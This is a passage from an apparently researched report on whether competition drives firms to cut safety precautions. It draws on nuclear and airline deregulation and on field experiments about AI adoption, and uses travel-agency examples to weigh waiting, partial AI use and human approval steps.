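In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners were more careful because they had more to lose. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so each day of operation in a competitive market used to earn a large profit. If a safety problem closed the plant for weeks, the owner lost weeks of profit and had to pay for repairs. Regulated utilities could base their prices on their costs, so they had a weaker reason to avoid closures.

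Unsafe events at reactors are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant once they excluded 2008 and 2009. Their result casts doubt on the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but it does not suggest that the sales made them more dangerous.

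Hausman also says that the result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that it might not hold for a plant about to shut permanently, since its owner has little future profit to protect. Nobody can directly measure whether the risk of a catastrophe changed. If a catastrophe happened, limited liability would mean the owner paid only part of the cost.

The study shows that firms under more pressure to make money need not take fewer precautions. They will be careful only if preventable accidents are expensive for the firm itself. The study compares owners with different incentives, so it does not test whether a cautious plant copies a bold neighbour.

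### Riskier newcomers and poorer airlines

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling which routes airlines flew and what they charged, but it kept its safety rules. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that the accident rate per flight fell by 54% between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after. The rate had been falling since the 1950s and stayed close to that trend after 1978, so deregulation had no obvious effect on it.

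The rate of accidents caused by equipment failure also fell, by 71%, when it should have risen if airlines had saved money on maintenance. One small study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation, yet the engines were no more likely to shut down. So firms under competition can cut a precaution because it was doing little good, and counting only the overhauls would have made this look like a race to the bottom.

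The new airlines that deregulation allowed into the market are the closest these studies come to a test of bold entrants. Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of death was about 1 in 870,000 flights across 19 new jet airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. The established airlines seem to have become much safer while competing with these riskier rivals, since the risk across all American domestic jet flights had been 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78, before most of the newcomers existed.

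The newcomers' figure comes from only three airlines with one fatal crash each. Most studies that counted all accidents, including those without deaths, found the new airlines no worse than the old ones, and one found they had about half as many accidents. The new airlines did have more accidents caused by pilot error, which may reflect inexperience rather than risk appetite. If so, they were more like Elm, the agency that had never thought about the danger, than like Fir.

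Competition might also reduce safety by making some firms poor. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each one's operating profit margin with its accident rate the following year. A margin 7.6 points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average rate in the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The effect was clearest among smaller airlines and did not appear among the largest.

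Rose's basic estimate of the link between profits and safety could still be due to chance because accidents are so rare, but it became stronger when she compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That comparison also makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. But according to BYU, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines close to their profit targets may be the most tempted to spend a little less on safety to reach them.

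If deployers of AI behave like the smaller airlines, the first agency to drop human approval might be one that is short of money, however cautious it was in better years. A price war could then lead several agencies to reduce precautions without copying one another.

### Four features that separate the cases

Four features help to explain why standards fell in some of these industries and held in others.

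| Industry | Can customers see how careful the firm is? | Do customers bear the harm? | How soon do failures show? | Can a regulator stop a firm? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime lending | They see whether it approves them | Partly, along with lenders and investors | Months or years later | Some firms, but many lenders were not banks | Somewhat laxer |
| Emissions tests | They see whether it passes their car | Very little | Hardly ever traceable to one station | Yes, by revoking its licence | Slightly laxer |
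| Credit ratings | The company that pays sees its rating | No, investors do | Often years later | It can decide whose ratings count in its rules | Less accurate, but disputed |
| Nuclear power | No | Partly, if they live nearby | Faults at once, disasters very rarely | Yes, by closing the plant | No worse, perhaps safer |
| Airlines | Hardly at all | Yes | At once, but crashes are rare | Yes, by grounding aircraft | No overall decline |

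When paying customers preferred a lax firm, as drivers and bond issuers did, their ability to judge quality well did not protect anyone. Airline passengers knew much less about what they were getting, but they did not want a careless airline, so no airline could attract them by advertising fewer inspections.

Airline passengers avoid the aircraft or airline involved in a crash only briefly, even though they are the ones who bear the harm. Rose reports that after a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight on the routes studied avoided one for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were within 10% of normal. After deregulation, an airline that had a fatal crash lost traffic equal to 10–15% of one month's total, mostly in the first two months, though this estimate is imprecise.

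Regulators could act more forcefully. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, the manufacturer's shares fell by about 10%, and by another 10% when the aviation regulator grounded every DC-10. The regulator also tightened the rules for small commuter airlines in the late 1970s, and their passenger death rate fell by more than half. But the power to stop a firm is of little use if the regulator cannot tell which firms are careless. In 2010 New York revoked the licences of 66 of its roughly 11,000 testing stations and suspended 109 more, but competition still made stations more lenient.

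Five industries are too few to show which of the four features matters most, especially since nuclear power and aviation share several of them, so the comparison can only suggest where to expect trouble.

### Three uses of AI

A company that runs a customer service chatbot is most like an airline without an aviation regulator. Its customers want correct answers but cannot check them in advance, and they bear the loss if an answer is wrong, as Jake Moffatt did until a tribunal made Air Canada pay. Chatbots make small mistakes far more often than airlines crash, so a company with a bad one could get a bad reputation fairly quickly. But many customers will never discover that an answer was wrong, and those who do may forget as quickly as the DC-10's passengers did. In most countries no authority inspects chatbots or takes them out of service. A cautious company whose rival installs a cheaper,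 less accurate chatbot therefore has less protection than the established airlines had.

An AI tool that screens job applicants is closer to a credit rating. Few outsiders can check its scores, and mistakes may take years to appear. Many never will, because an employer does not find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The parallel is imperfect, since applicants do not pay for their scores and cannot shop around for a generous one. Employers are under pressure to screen cheaply and quickly. If one company stops having a person review rejections, its rivals can see the saving much more easily than the good candidates it has lost. A regulator could make a difference. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems, including the duty to suspend a risky one, will cover many hiring tools.

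Which precedent applies to an AI agent with access to company systems depends on what goes wrong. If an agent deletes a travel agency's bookings, the business stops at once, much as a reactor stops after a fault. The agency loses sales until it recovers, so it has good reason to limit the agent's access even if a rival does not. However, it has no outside inspector to shut the agent down, and many of the organisations in EY's international survey could not do so immediately themselves. If the agent instead leaks customers' passport details unnoticed, the agency keeps trading and its customers bear the harm. The agency is then more like a testing station that passes a polluting car, and it has little reason to keep a precaution that its rivals have dropped.

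## Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do?

The studies of mortgage lenders and vehicle testers measured how careful firms were. Research on rivalry among firms that use AI has mostly measured the earlier decisions of whether to adopt it and how much to spend on it. Those decisions still matter here, because if firms ignored their rivals even when setting an AI budget, there would be less reason to expect them to copy a rival's precautions.

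### Four reasons why firms adopt at different times

Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a new technology from firm to firm. It is usually slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last firms adopt the technology. Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), in *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects*, grouped the explanations for this pattern into four effects and tested them on the spread of computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering.

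The rank effect comes from differences between firms. A large factory may gain more than a small one from a new machine and so be willing to pay more for it. As the price falls, firms buy in order of how much they gain, so a firm that buys late is not reacting to other firms.

Under the stock effect, a firm gains less from adopting a new machine as more of its rivals adopt it. Firms with the machine have lower costs, so they produce more, and the market price falls. Eventually another machine would not pay for itself.

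Under the order effect, firms gain more by adopting a technology early. The first adopters may get the best sites or hire the few workers who know how to use the technology. Firms therefore hurry to adopt, but once the best sites and workers are taken, latecomers have less to gain.

Finally, knowledge spreads by contact, much like an infection. In the simplest version of this epidemic effect, which Karshenas and Stoneman borrow from biology, the number of new users depends on how often users and non-users meet:

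new users per year = θ × (S / N) × (N − S)

N is the number of firms, S is the number already using the technology, and θ is the rate at which contact leads to adoption. With 100 firms and a θ of 0.5, 4.5 more firms would adopt the technology per year if 10 already used it, and 12.5 more would if 50 did. With 90 users, the figure would fall back to 4.5 because only 10 firms would be left to adopt it.

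Of these, the stock effect would make it easiest for a cautious firm to stay out. Suppose eleven travel agencies are deciding whether to buy an AI agent, which would cost them 9, 11, 13 and so on up to 29 to install. The agent is worth 30 to an agency that is the only one to have it, and 2 less for each rival that also has one. The agency with the lowest cost buys first and the next five follow. The seventh would pay 21 for an agent now worth 18, so it stays out, as do the four agencies with higher costs. Any of those five would have bought the agent if nobody else had.

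In the earlier example of eleven agencies, strategic complementarity led all the others to adopt after the boldest did. If the gain from adopting fell by 2 with each adopter, instead of rising by 2, almost half the agencies could remain non-adopters. Precautions could survive in the same way. If the agencies without human approval were all competing for the customers who cared most about price, each new one would gain less, and an agency that kept human approval could do well by serving everyone else.

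Karshenas and Stoneman found strong evidence of rank and epidemic effects in the adoption of machine tools, but little evidence of stock or order effects. *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects of Technology Adoption*, a 2009 study of banks' overdraft programmes, reports that later researchers also struggled to find stock and order effects, though the study itself found some evidence of them.

So the force most likely to keep cautious firms from adopting has been hard to detect, but that does not prove that firms adopt because their rivals do. The gains from adopting could shrink for one reason and grow for another, and the two changes could cancel out. The epidemic effect is also ambiguous. Karshenas and Stoneman note that it might reflect information passing between firms, or "pressure of social emulation and competition".

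It is hard to tell from adoption dates whether firms adopt AI because their rivals do, since firms in the same industry may all buy a technology when its price falls. An experiment avoids this problem by changing only what some firms believe about their rivals.

### Telling firms what their rivals had done

*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in late 2025 as part of a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. The respondents were senior executives, mostly interviewed by telephone. Of the 5,067 firms that took part, 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries answered all the key questions about AI. More than half of these had fewer than 15 employees.

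Each executive first guessed what percentage of similar firms (those of about the same size in the same sector) had invested in AI by June 2025, once for their own country and once for Germany, France and Italy together. A random half of the firms then received the actual percentages, taken from an earlier round of the survey, in a message that described the other firms as "potential competitors". Finally, all the executives predicted how many similar firms would invest in AI in the next 12 months, and said what share of their own firm's investment they expected to put into AI.

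Most firms had guessed too low, on average underestimating investment by similar domestic firms by 14 percentage points and by similar firms in the three big countries by 7. The size of the domestic gap is uncertain. A summary that Baumann and colleagues wrote for the central bank's edition puts it above 20 points, while the averages in the main text, about 28% actual investment against guesses of about 16%, suggest about 12. All three figures show that firms underestimated domestic investment.

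The guesses also depended very little on the firm's country. The share of firms that had actually invested ranged from about a fifth in Greece to well over a third in Austria, but the average guess was between roughly 12% and 22% in every country. Firms in every country believed that the three big economies were ahead of their own, although half of the twelve countries were above the big-three average. An executive who feels that rivals are racing ahead, or that nobody is doing much, may therefore be wrong.

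The information changed both expectations and plans.

| Average answer after the information stage | Firms told nothing | Firms told the actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| Similar domestic firms that will invest in AI in the next 12 months | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Similar firms in Germany, France and Italy that will invest | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Share of own investment planned for AI | 8.33% | 10.13% |

The informed firms planned to give AI a share of investment about a fifth larger than the other group did. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The two groups were almost identical beforehand, with 69% and 70% already using AI.

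The "actual" shares were estimates. Baumann and colleagues divided firms into 96 groups by country, sector and size. The groups averaged 56 respondents, but the smallest had only three. Executives seem to have allowed for this uncertainty, since they moved about a third of the way from their own guess towards the figure they heard.

### How strongly firms respond to rivals

Every informed firm heard the domestic and foreign figures together, so comparing the informed and uninformed halves of the sample cannot show which figure changed firms' plans. Baumann and colleagues separated the two effects by using the errors in firms' earlier estimates. A firm that had been right about foreign rivals but 20 points too low about domestic ones was surprised only by the domestic figure, while another might have been surprised only by the foreign one.

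The method then compares firms that had made the same mistake. Suppose two firms both guessed far too low, and only one was told the true figure. If that firm's estimate of domestic rivals' investment ended up 10 points higher than the other's, and it planned to put 5.7 points more of its own investment into AI, each extra point of expected rival investment would raise its own planned AI investment by 0.57 points. Baumann and colleagues average many such comparisons, giving more weight to firms that had been badly wrong and that revised their estimates.

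The estimate is 0.57, which is a strong response. A firm that came to expect another 10% of its domestic rivals to invest would raise its planned share from about 8% to about 14%. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.24 to 0.90, so the response could be much weaker or stronger.

The estimate for foreign rivals is −0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero but significantly different from the domestic estimate. This result makes it less likely that executives were giving the answer the interviewer seemed to want, because they would then presumably have responded to the foreign figure as well.

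These numbers are for how much firms planned to invest. The estimated effect on whether a firm would invest at all was similar in size, at 0.54 percentage points for each extra point of expected domestic investment, but too imprecise to rule out zero. About three-quarters of the firms already planned to invest something, so fewer were left who could be persuaded to start. The cascade among the eleven agencies depended on yes-or-no decisions, and this experiment gives much weaker evidence about those than about budget size.

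The firms hardly mentioned risk when they explained their own behaviour. Among those that used AI, the most common reason was to improve their core processes. The two most common reasons for using it little or not at all were seeing no use for it and lacking the skills. The survey also listed distrust of AI's answers and concerns about data or ethics, but fewer firms chose these. Many firms that appear to be holding back may not know what they would do with AI, and learning that similar firms had found a use for it could change their minds without making them more willing to take risks.

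### Competition or learning

A firm might respond to its rivals' investment because it fears losing business to them, or because it takes their investment as a sign that AI is useful. Only the fear of losing business supports the claim about bold deployers. Baumann and colleagues show how the two combine in a simple model, in which a firm's profit from investing an amount k is:

profit = A × k − ½k²

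A is the return on each unit of investment. The second term is a cost that grows faster than the investment itself, so the firm does best by setting k equal to A. The return depends partly on what other firms do, which gives:

k = (1 − λ)R + λ(1 − χ)H + λχF

- R is how productive the firm expects the technology to be.
- H is how much it expects other firms in its own country to invest.
- F is how much it expects foreign firms to invest.
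- λ is the weight that other firms' investment has in its decision.
- χ is the part of that weight that belongs to foreign firms.

Suppose λ is 0.5, χ is 0.2 and a firm starts with R, H and F all at 10, so that it invests 10. It then hears that domestic rivals will invest 20. Competition alone raises its investment by 4, to 14. If the news also persuades the firm that the technology is worth 12, it invests another 1. An observer who sees only the rise from 10 to 15 cannot tell that competition caused four-fifths of it, because with a different λ competition might have caused none.

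The gap between domestic and foreign rivals does not show whether firms are responding to competition or learning from their rivals, either. Domestic rivals are usually closer competitors, but they also work in the same language, under the same laws and with similar customers, so their choices are a better guide to what AI would do for the firm.

Baumann and colleagues therefore compared different kinds of firms. A monopolist could learn from firms elsewhere but has no rivals to fear, so if competition matters, the response should be stronger where competition is stronger. The first column below shows the estimated response to each extra point of expected domestic investment. The second shows, more directly, how much more AI investment informed firms planned for each point by which they had underestimated their domestic rivals.

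| Type of firm | Response to expected domestic investment | Direct response to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Sales up to €2 million | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Sales above €2 million | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Less concentrated market | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| More concentrated market | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Sector with little foreign trade | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Sector with more foreign trade | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Exports a small share of sales | 0.71 | 0.14 |
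| Exports a large share of sales | 0.49 | 0.15 |

In the first column, every comparison fits the competition explanation. Small firms, firms in crowded markets and firms that depend on domestic customers all respond more. But Baumann and colleagues call this only suggestive, because in each pair the information changed one group's beliefs too little for a reliable estimate. Judging by the standard errors, chance could easily produce differences as large as any of the four.

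The second column gives further reason for doubt, because firms in crowded markets and firms in concentrated ones changed their plans by almost the same amount when they heard the news. The method divides the change in plans by the change in expectations about domestic rivals. The estimate for crowded markets is twice as large mainly because firms there changed their expectations only half as much. The same is true of exporters. The experiment therefore shows that firms respond to domestic rivals, but gives little evidence of why.

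Even a clean separation would not show that firms adopt AI for fear of falling behind, because λ in the model covers any reason why AI becomes more profitable when other firms use it. For example, if many agencies in a city use AI agents, local consultants learn to install them and booking systems start to support them. AI agents could then become more worthwhile even for an agency that has lost no customers to its rivals.

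### Robots but not AI in Italy

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gave a different result. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) used a Bank of Italy survey from February to May 2025. About 3,080 firms with at least 20 employees answered the relevant questions. Half learned what share of firms of similar size in their sector used robots or AI, and all then said whether they intended to use each technology by 2027.

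Italian firms had underestimated their rivals' adoption by even more, about 25 percentage points on average. In the group that received no information, executives expected only 19% of their competitors to be using robots or AI by 2027, although 52% of these executives planned to use generative AI themselves. Many must have believed they were ahead of their competitors when they were about average.

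The information raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. Each extra percentage point in the share of competitors that a firm expected to adopt either technology raised its own chance of planning to use robots by about 0.70 points. The information had no significant effect on plans to use AI. The share of firms planning to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, rose by 2.1 points, and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out increases of up to about 7 points for predictive AI and 5 points for generative AI, so the true effects could be similar to the effect on robots.

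Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may take a rival's robots more seriously because most firms that have robots use them extensively, whereas many are only experimenting with AI. Plans to use AI were also already common, so they had less room to rise. Another possible reason is that manufacturers took the message as news about robots, since it gave one figure for robots and AI combined.

The result for robots is not especially secure. Its p-value of 0.029 passes the usual test for a single result but would fail a strict correction for testing three technologies. About 95% of the firms could also change their original guess after reading the information, and the suspiciously accurate guesses of informed firms suggest that some did. Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced the guesses with predictions based on each firm's characteristics, which makes the estimate of 0.70 less precise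 but does not affect the simple comparison between the two halves of the sample.

The European and Italian results conflict less than they appear to. The Italian experiment found no significant effect on whether firms would use AI, and the European experiment found none on whether they would invest in it. The European experiment did find a clear effect on how much firms would invest, but the Italian experiment did not measure planned amounts. Quite possibly, news about rivals mostly leads firms that already use AI to spend more on it.

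The evidence on competition from the two experiments is inconsistent, though. In Italy, the response was somewhat stronger in more concentrated markets and among firms with higher profit margins, the opposite of what the competition explanation predicts. It was also stronger among firms with small market shares, which fits that explanation better. None of these differences was statistically significant. Because the effect appeared even where competition was weak, Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must have played some part.

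### What German firms did a year later

Executives may not carry out their plans, because they forget them or run out of money. A German experiment followed firms long enough to see what some of them did. The registered design, Menkhoff's *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), called for about 6,000 firms to take part in June 2024, in three groups. One would hear about studies in which generative AI had made workers more productive, another would hear how many firms in its industry used AI, and the third would hear nothing.

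In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) reports that the information made firms more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity, though no more certain. A year later, adoption was more likely in informed firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. One would expect this pattern if the information mattered, since persuading an employee who cannot approve a purchase should change little. This is the only one of the three experiments that found an effect on actual adoption.

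However, Menkhoff attributes the later adoption to firms' greater optimism about productivity, which could have come from hearing about the productivity studies as well as about their industry. The result is therefore better evidence that firms adopt AI when they learn it is useful than that they adopt it to keep up with rivals.

Firms that already used AI cut their prices after learning how many others in their industry used it. They may have expected to keep their savings from AI as profit, then realised that rivals had the same savings and could undercut them. The same kind of competition put pressure on the careful agency in the example of two agencies.

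The news seems to have intensified price competition among firms already using AI, but firms that had not yet adopted it became more optimistic about their own business. If they had mainly feared losing customers to rivals with AI, the news should have made them more pessimistic. They may have concluded that AI worked and that they would soon benefit from it too, which again looks like learning.

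### Executives who say they feel pressure

When asked directly, executives often report pressure to move fast or say they put speed first, as they did in the Deloitte and EY polls. Both firms sell advice on adopting and controlling AI, so they benefit if clients believe they must hurry and need help to do it safely.

Such answers are also hard to interpret because the pressure could come from rivals, a board that wants lower costs, investors, or staff who already use AI at home. An executive may not know which matters most. The experiments show that executives are often badly wrong about what their competitors are doing, so feeling left behind is not good evidence that a firm is behind.

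Surveys like these may create some of the pressure they report. In the European experiment, telling firms just two figures about their rivals raised their planned AI investment by about a fifth. A supplier that publishes a survey in which most companies use AI gives readers similar information, often with far higher figures than a government survey would produce. The supplier can profit from this without misleading anyone, because most of the European firms had underestimated their rivals.

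### Spending on AI and care in using it

None of the three experiments measured precautions. The European experiment's questions were about money, and a larger AI budget could mean either more or less care. A travel agency that raises AI's share of its investment from 8% to 10% might spend the difference on a more powerful agent with access to every booking, or just as plausibly on tests, staff training and a system for switching its AI agent off. If the agency had been letting staff use free chatbots without rules, a proper budget could make it considerably safer.

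Firms notice a rival's new AI product more easily than an approval step it has dropped, so they should be less likely to copy cuts to safeguards than to copy AI adoption. But they can still respond to what they imagine their rivals are doing. If executives misjudge AI investment, which is relatively visible, by 14 points or more, they could easily be more wrong about their rivals' safeguards.

If firms misjudge how careful their rivals are, the direction of the error matters. Both Baumann and colleagues and Cullen and colleagues suggest that governments could speed up the spread of technology cheaply by telling firms how many of their peers already use it. The same method could test the claim about bold deployers. A researcher could ask travel agencies what share of their rivals require a person to approve large refunds, tell half of them the true share, and check a year later which agencies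 still had the requirement. Some agencies that had overestimated their rivals' caution might drop the approval step after learning the true share, while those that had underestimated it might decide they could keep the step and still compete.

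## Can a cautious firm wait, or use AI only in part?

A firm that hears its rivals are investing in AI, as firms did in the European field experiment, can still wait a year before doing anything. Bold rivals put little pressure on a cautious firm if it would lose little by waiting, but if it would lose a lot, it may deploy before it is ready, even with a small risk appetite.

### What a year's delay is worth

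Suppose a travel agency could let an AI agent handle its customers' passport details. The agent would save the agency $50,000 this year and $50,000 next year. But there is a 20% chance that it has a flaw that would leak the details in its first year of use, in which case the agency would save nothing and lose $300,000. By next year, security researchers will have found out whether the flaw exists.

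If the agency starts now, it has an 80% chance of saving $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $300,000, for an average gain of $20,000. If it waits, it has an 80% chance of learning that the agent is sound and saving $50,000 next year. Otherwise it never uses the agent and gains nothing, so the average gain from waiting is $40,000. The $20,000 difference is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying a decision until it knows more.

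| Situation | Average result of starting now | Average result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| A leak would cost only $30,000 to put right | $74,000 | $40,000 |
| Nobody will know more next year | $20,000 | $0 |
| The agency would bear only 30% of the damage | $62,000 | $40,000 |
| Waiting would lose the agency $25,000 of business | $20,000 | $15,000 |

Waiting is better here only because the damage would be severe and permanent and because better information is coming. An agency like Cedar, which would bear 30% of the damage, has no reason to wait. In the last row, competition makes a cautious agency start early, even though it still considers the agent just as dangerous.

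### Why adoption should be gradual

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched would then be unable to go back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should switch when:

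this year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to go back × loss if stuck

The loss includes the lasting damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows.

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology could not stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress justifies more delay because it also increases the damage the technology can do.

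These waits are long partly because the example starts with two equally good technologies, so switching gains nothing at first. Under the paper's formula, no sector would switch for about 18 years in the slower case. A firm whose AI agent saves money from the first day has a much stronger reason to start using it.

Firms follow the same rule but count only the damage they would bear themselves. In one illustration, the most dangerous sector could do damage worth five times its output, and its firms would bear less than half of that. Under the formula, they switch after about 31 years, though waiting about 43 would be best for society. Competition does not cause the early switch, because each sector in the model has a single representative firm.

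### When waiting teaches nothing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through real use. Under learning by doing, people learn nothing about the harms from a year's delay if nobody uses the technology during that year.

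Gans's model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4 per period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The more AI society uses in the first period, the more likely it is to discover any harm before the second. The table shows the best level of AI use in the first period, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | People learn by using it and can stop | People learn by using it but cannot stop |
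|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 27% | None | All | 45% |
| 35% | None | All | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

(These figures come from the model's payoffs, because some formulas printed in the January 2024 draft do not follow from them.)

At 35%, AI does more harm than good on average in the first period. Using it is still worthwhile if people can stop, because they will either discover the harm and avoid it later or learn that they can continue safely. If they cannot stop, learning by doing makes optimists more careful and moderate pessimists less careful, and both groups should use AI in part.

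The case for waiting depends on what a firm is worried about. A travel agency can test whether its AI agent calculates refunds correctly. It will have more trouble testing whether customers learn to trick the agent, since that depends on how people behave once they get used to it. Gans makes a similar point about schools, where a short trial might show that AI makes assessment harder but miss later gains from personalised teaching.

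### Who goes first?

Gans asks what would be best for society, but a single firm has a further reason to delay. In the 35% case, trying AI out brings an average loss of 0.4 in the first period and an average gain of 0.585 in the second, after discounting. If a rival tries it first and everyone sees the result, a firm that waited gets the 0.585 gain without the 0.4 loss. Firms may then all wait for one another, like the developers in the model by Choi and colleagues.

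Bold firms may break this deadlock. Fir would accept the danger because it has a large risk appetite, while Birch would start because it thought there was hardly any danger. Either firm would be running an experiment from which cautious agencies could learn without taking the risk themselves, although customers would bear part of the damage without having agreed to take part. A cautious firm can therefore benefit from a bold rival, which the claim about a race to the bottom leaves out.

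Waiting helps less if firms keep their failures quiet. Suppose a cautious agency thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is harmful, and then hears of no problems for a year. If harm had a 90% chance of coming to light in that time, the agency should lower its estimate to about 2%. If that chance was only 30%, it should lower its estimate only to about 15%.

### Why firms stay out

By August 2026, 22% of American businesses used AI, and 42% of those with at least 250 employees did, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (2026). Few of the businesses not using it seem to be waiting in the sense described above.

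Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months for their reasons, and they could give more than one. According to LendingTree, a loan comparison website that analysed the answers, 61.6% said AI did not apply to their business, 22.0% cited a lack of knowledge, 20.7% privacy concerns, 6.9% cost and 2.8% legal restrictions.

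The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56.2% of American businesses had no plans to use AI. Together, the two sets of figures imply that about 35% of businesses had no plans and saw no use for it, while about 12% had no plans and worried about privacy.

Another possible answer, that the technology was not mature enough, comes closest to deliberate waiting. In North Carolina, whose results closely match the national ones, the NC Department of Commerce found that 13% of businesses without plans to use AI chose this answer and 22% chose privacy or security. Because some may have chosen both, between 22% and 35% gave at least one of these cautious reasons, or roughly 12–20% of all businesses in the state. Even that range may be too high, because a builder who sees no use for AI might also choose privacy.

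Some of the firms that are really waiting may be missing from these figures. About 22% of American businesses did not know whether they would use AI in the next six months, and the Census Bureau did not ask them why. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, suggests that many of them are still working out how AI might fit into their operations. Bonney and colleagues report that only about a tenth of the businesses approached answered the survey.

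European firms give similar reasons. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They grouped a lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment and seeing no use for AI as "mismatch" obstacles. These obstacles kept close to a fifth of firms from using AI, while legal, ethical and privacy concerns held back close to 10% and cost held back about 4%.

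On average over 2021–24, industries with more legal, ethical and privacy concerns had fewer firms using at least three kinds of AI, while industries with more mismatch did not. In 2025, mismatch went with less use and the legal, ethical and privacy concerns did not. These concerns had not gone away, since more firms mentioned legal uncertainty and data protection in 2025 than before, but they were no longer more common in the industries that used less AI.

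Perhaps firms had found ways to use AI despite their worries, or had decided to accept the risk. Cette and colleagues think a lack of expertise, data and compatible systems became the main constraint as AI spread. But their data cover whole industries, and the obstacles are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Using AI may also make firms notice problems they would not otherwise have mentioned.

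Given these surveys, the claim about bold deployers is less relevant to many firms without AI. A firm that sees no use for AI has not chosen a higher safety standard than its rivals, and it might adopt AI as soon as somebody showed it a use.

### What does staying out cost?

Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI more broadly tended to perform better commercially. The correlation was robust, whether they measured breadth by business functions, workers' tasks or investment in changing operations.

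Results for the largest companies are mixed. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score each company's annual reports from 2016 to 2025 on a five-point scale, from no mention of its own use of AI to AI embedded throughout the business. By 2025, 21% of the companies had reached one of the top two levels. Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling at first as adoption rose but ending higher among companies that made substantial use of AI. Revenue per employee, the paper's measure of productivity, did not differ significantly.

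Yu and colleagues make no claim about cause and effect. A J-curve could mean that firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it, in which case a late starter would both pay and benefit later. It could equally mean that companies with falling profits are more inclined to experiment with AI. Since very few S&P 500 companies go out of business, the study is little help in judging whether a small firm could survive without AI.

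Journal of Accountancy's *AI early adopters pull ahead but face rising risk, global report finds* describes a survey of 1,735 executives. Among those whose business model AI had already changed substantially, 73% said it gave them a strategic advantage, but 69% called AI a top-ten or major risk. These are opinions, and executives who have rebuilt a business around AI are unlikely to say it gave them no advantage.

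Users and non-users could differ in performance even if AI had no effect. Suppose 50 well-run travel agencies grow by 6% a year and 50 badly run ones by 2%, with or without AI. If 40 of the well-run agencies and 10 of the others adopt it, the users will grow by an average of 5.2% and the non-users by 2.8%. A non-user that saw only these averages might wrongly conclude that not using AI lowered its growth by 2.4 percentage points a year.

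There is good evidence that stronger firms adopt AI first. Cette and colleagues found more use of AI in industries that had invested heavily in management and computer training before the period studied. Among the technology companies in the S&P 500, those with more employees and higher market values relative to their assets used more AI. A study of French firms by Lo Turco and Sterlacchini, summarised in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), found that having data security systems and computer training in 2018 both predicted adopting AI for the first time in 2020. So at least in France, some early adopters of AI were already taking more care of their data than firms that did not adopt it.

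The average cost of staying out therefore looks modest so far, which fits the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which most firms had seen little measurable effect on jobs or productivity. But losses may be much larger than average in trades such as translation, where customers can easily compare prices. The figures also come from a period when most firms used AI narrowly, and agents have improved so quickly since then that waiting could soon cost much more.

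### Using AI in part

A firm can often get most of the benefit of AI without taking its worst risk. Suppose the travel agency lets its agent handle bookings this year but keeps it away from passport details. This saves $30,000 instead of $50,000, with no danger of a leak. Next year the agency gives the agent full access if researchers have found no flaw, and otherwise keeps the restriction. On average, the agency gains a total of $76,000 over the two years, compared with $40,000 if it waits and $20,000 if it gives the agent full access now.

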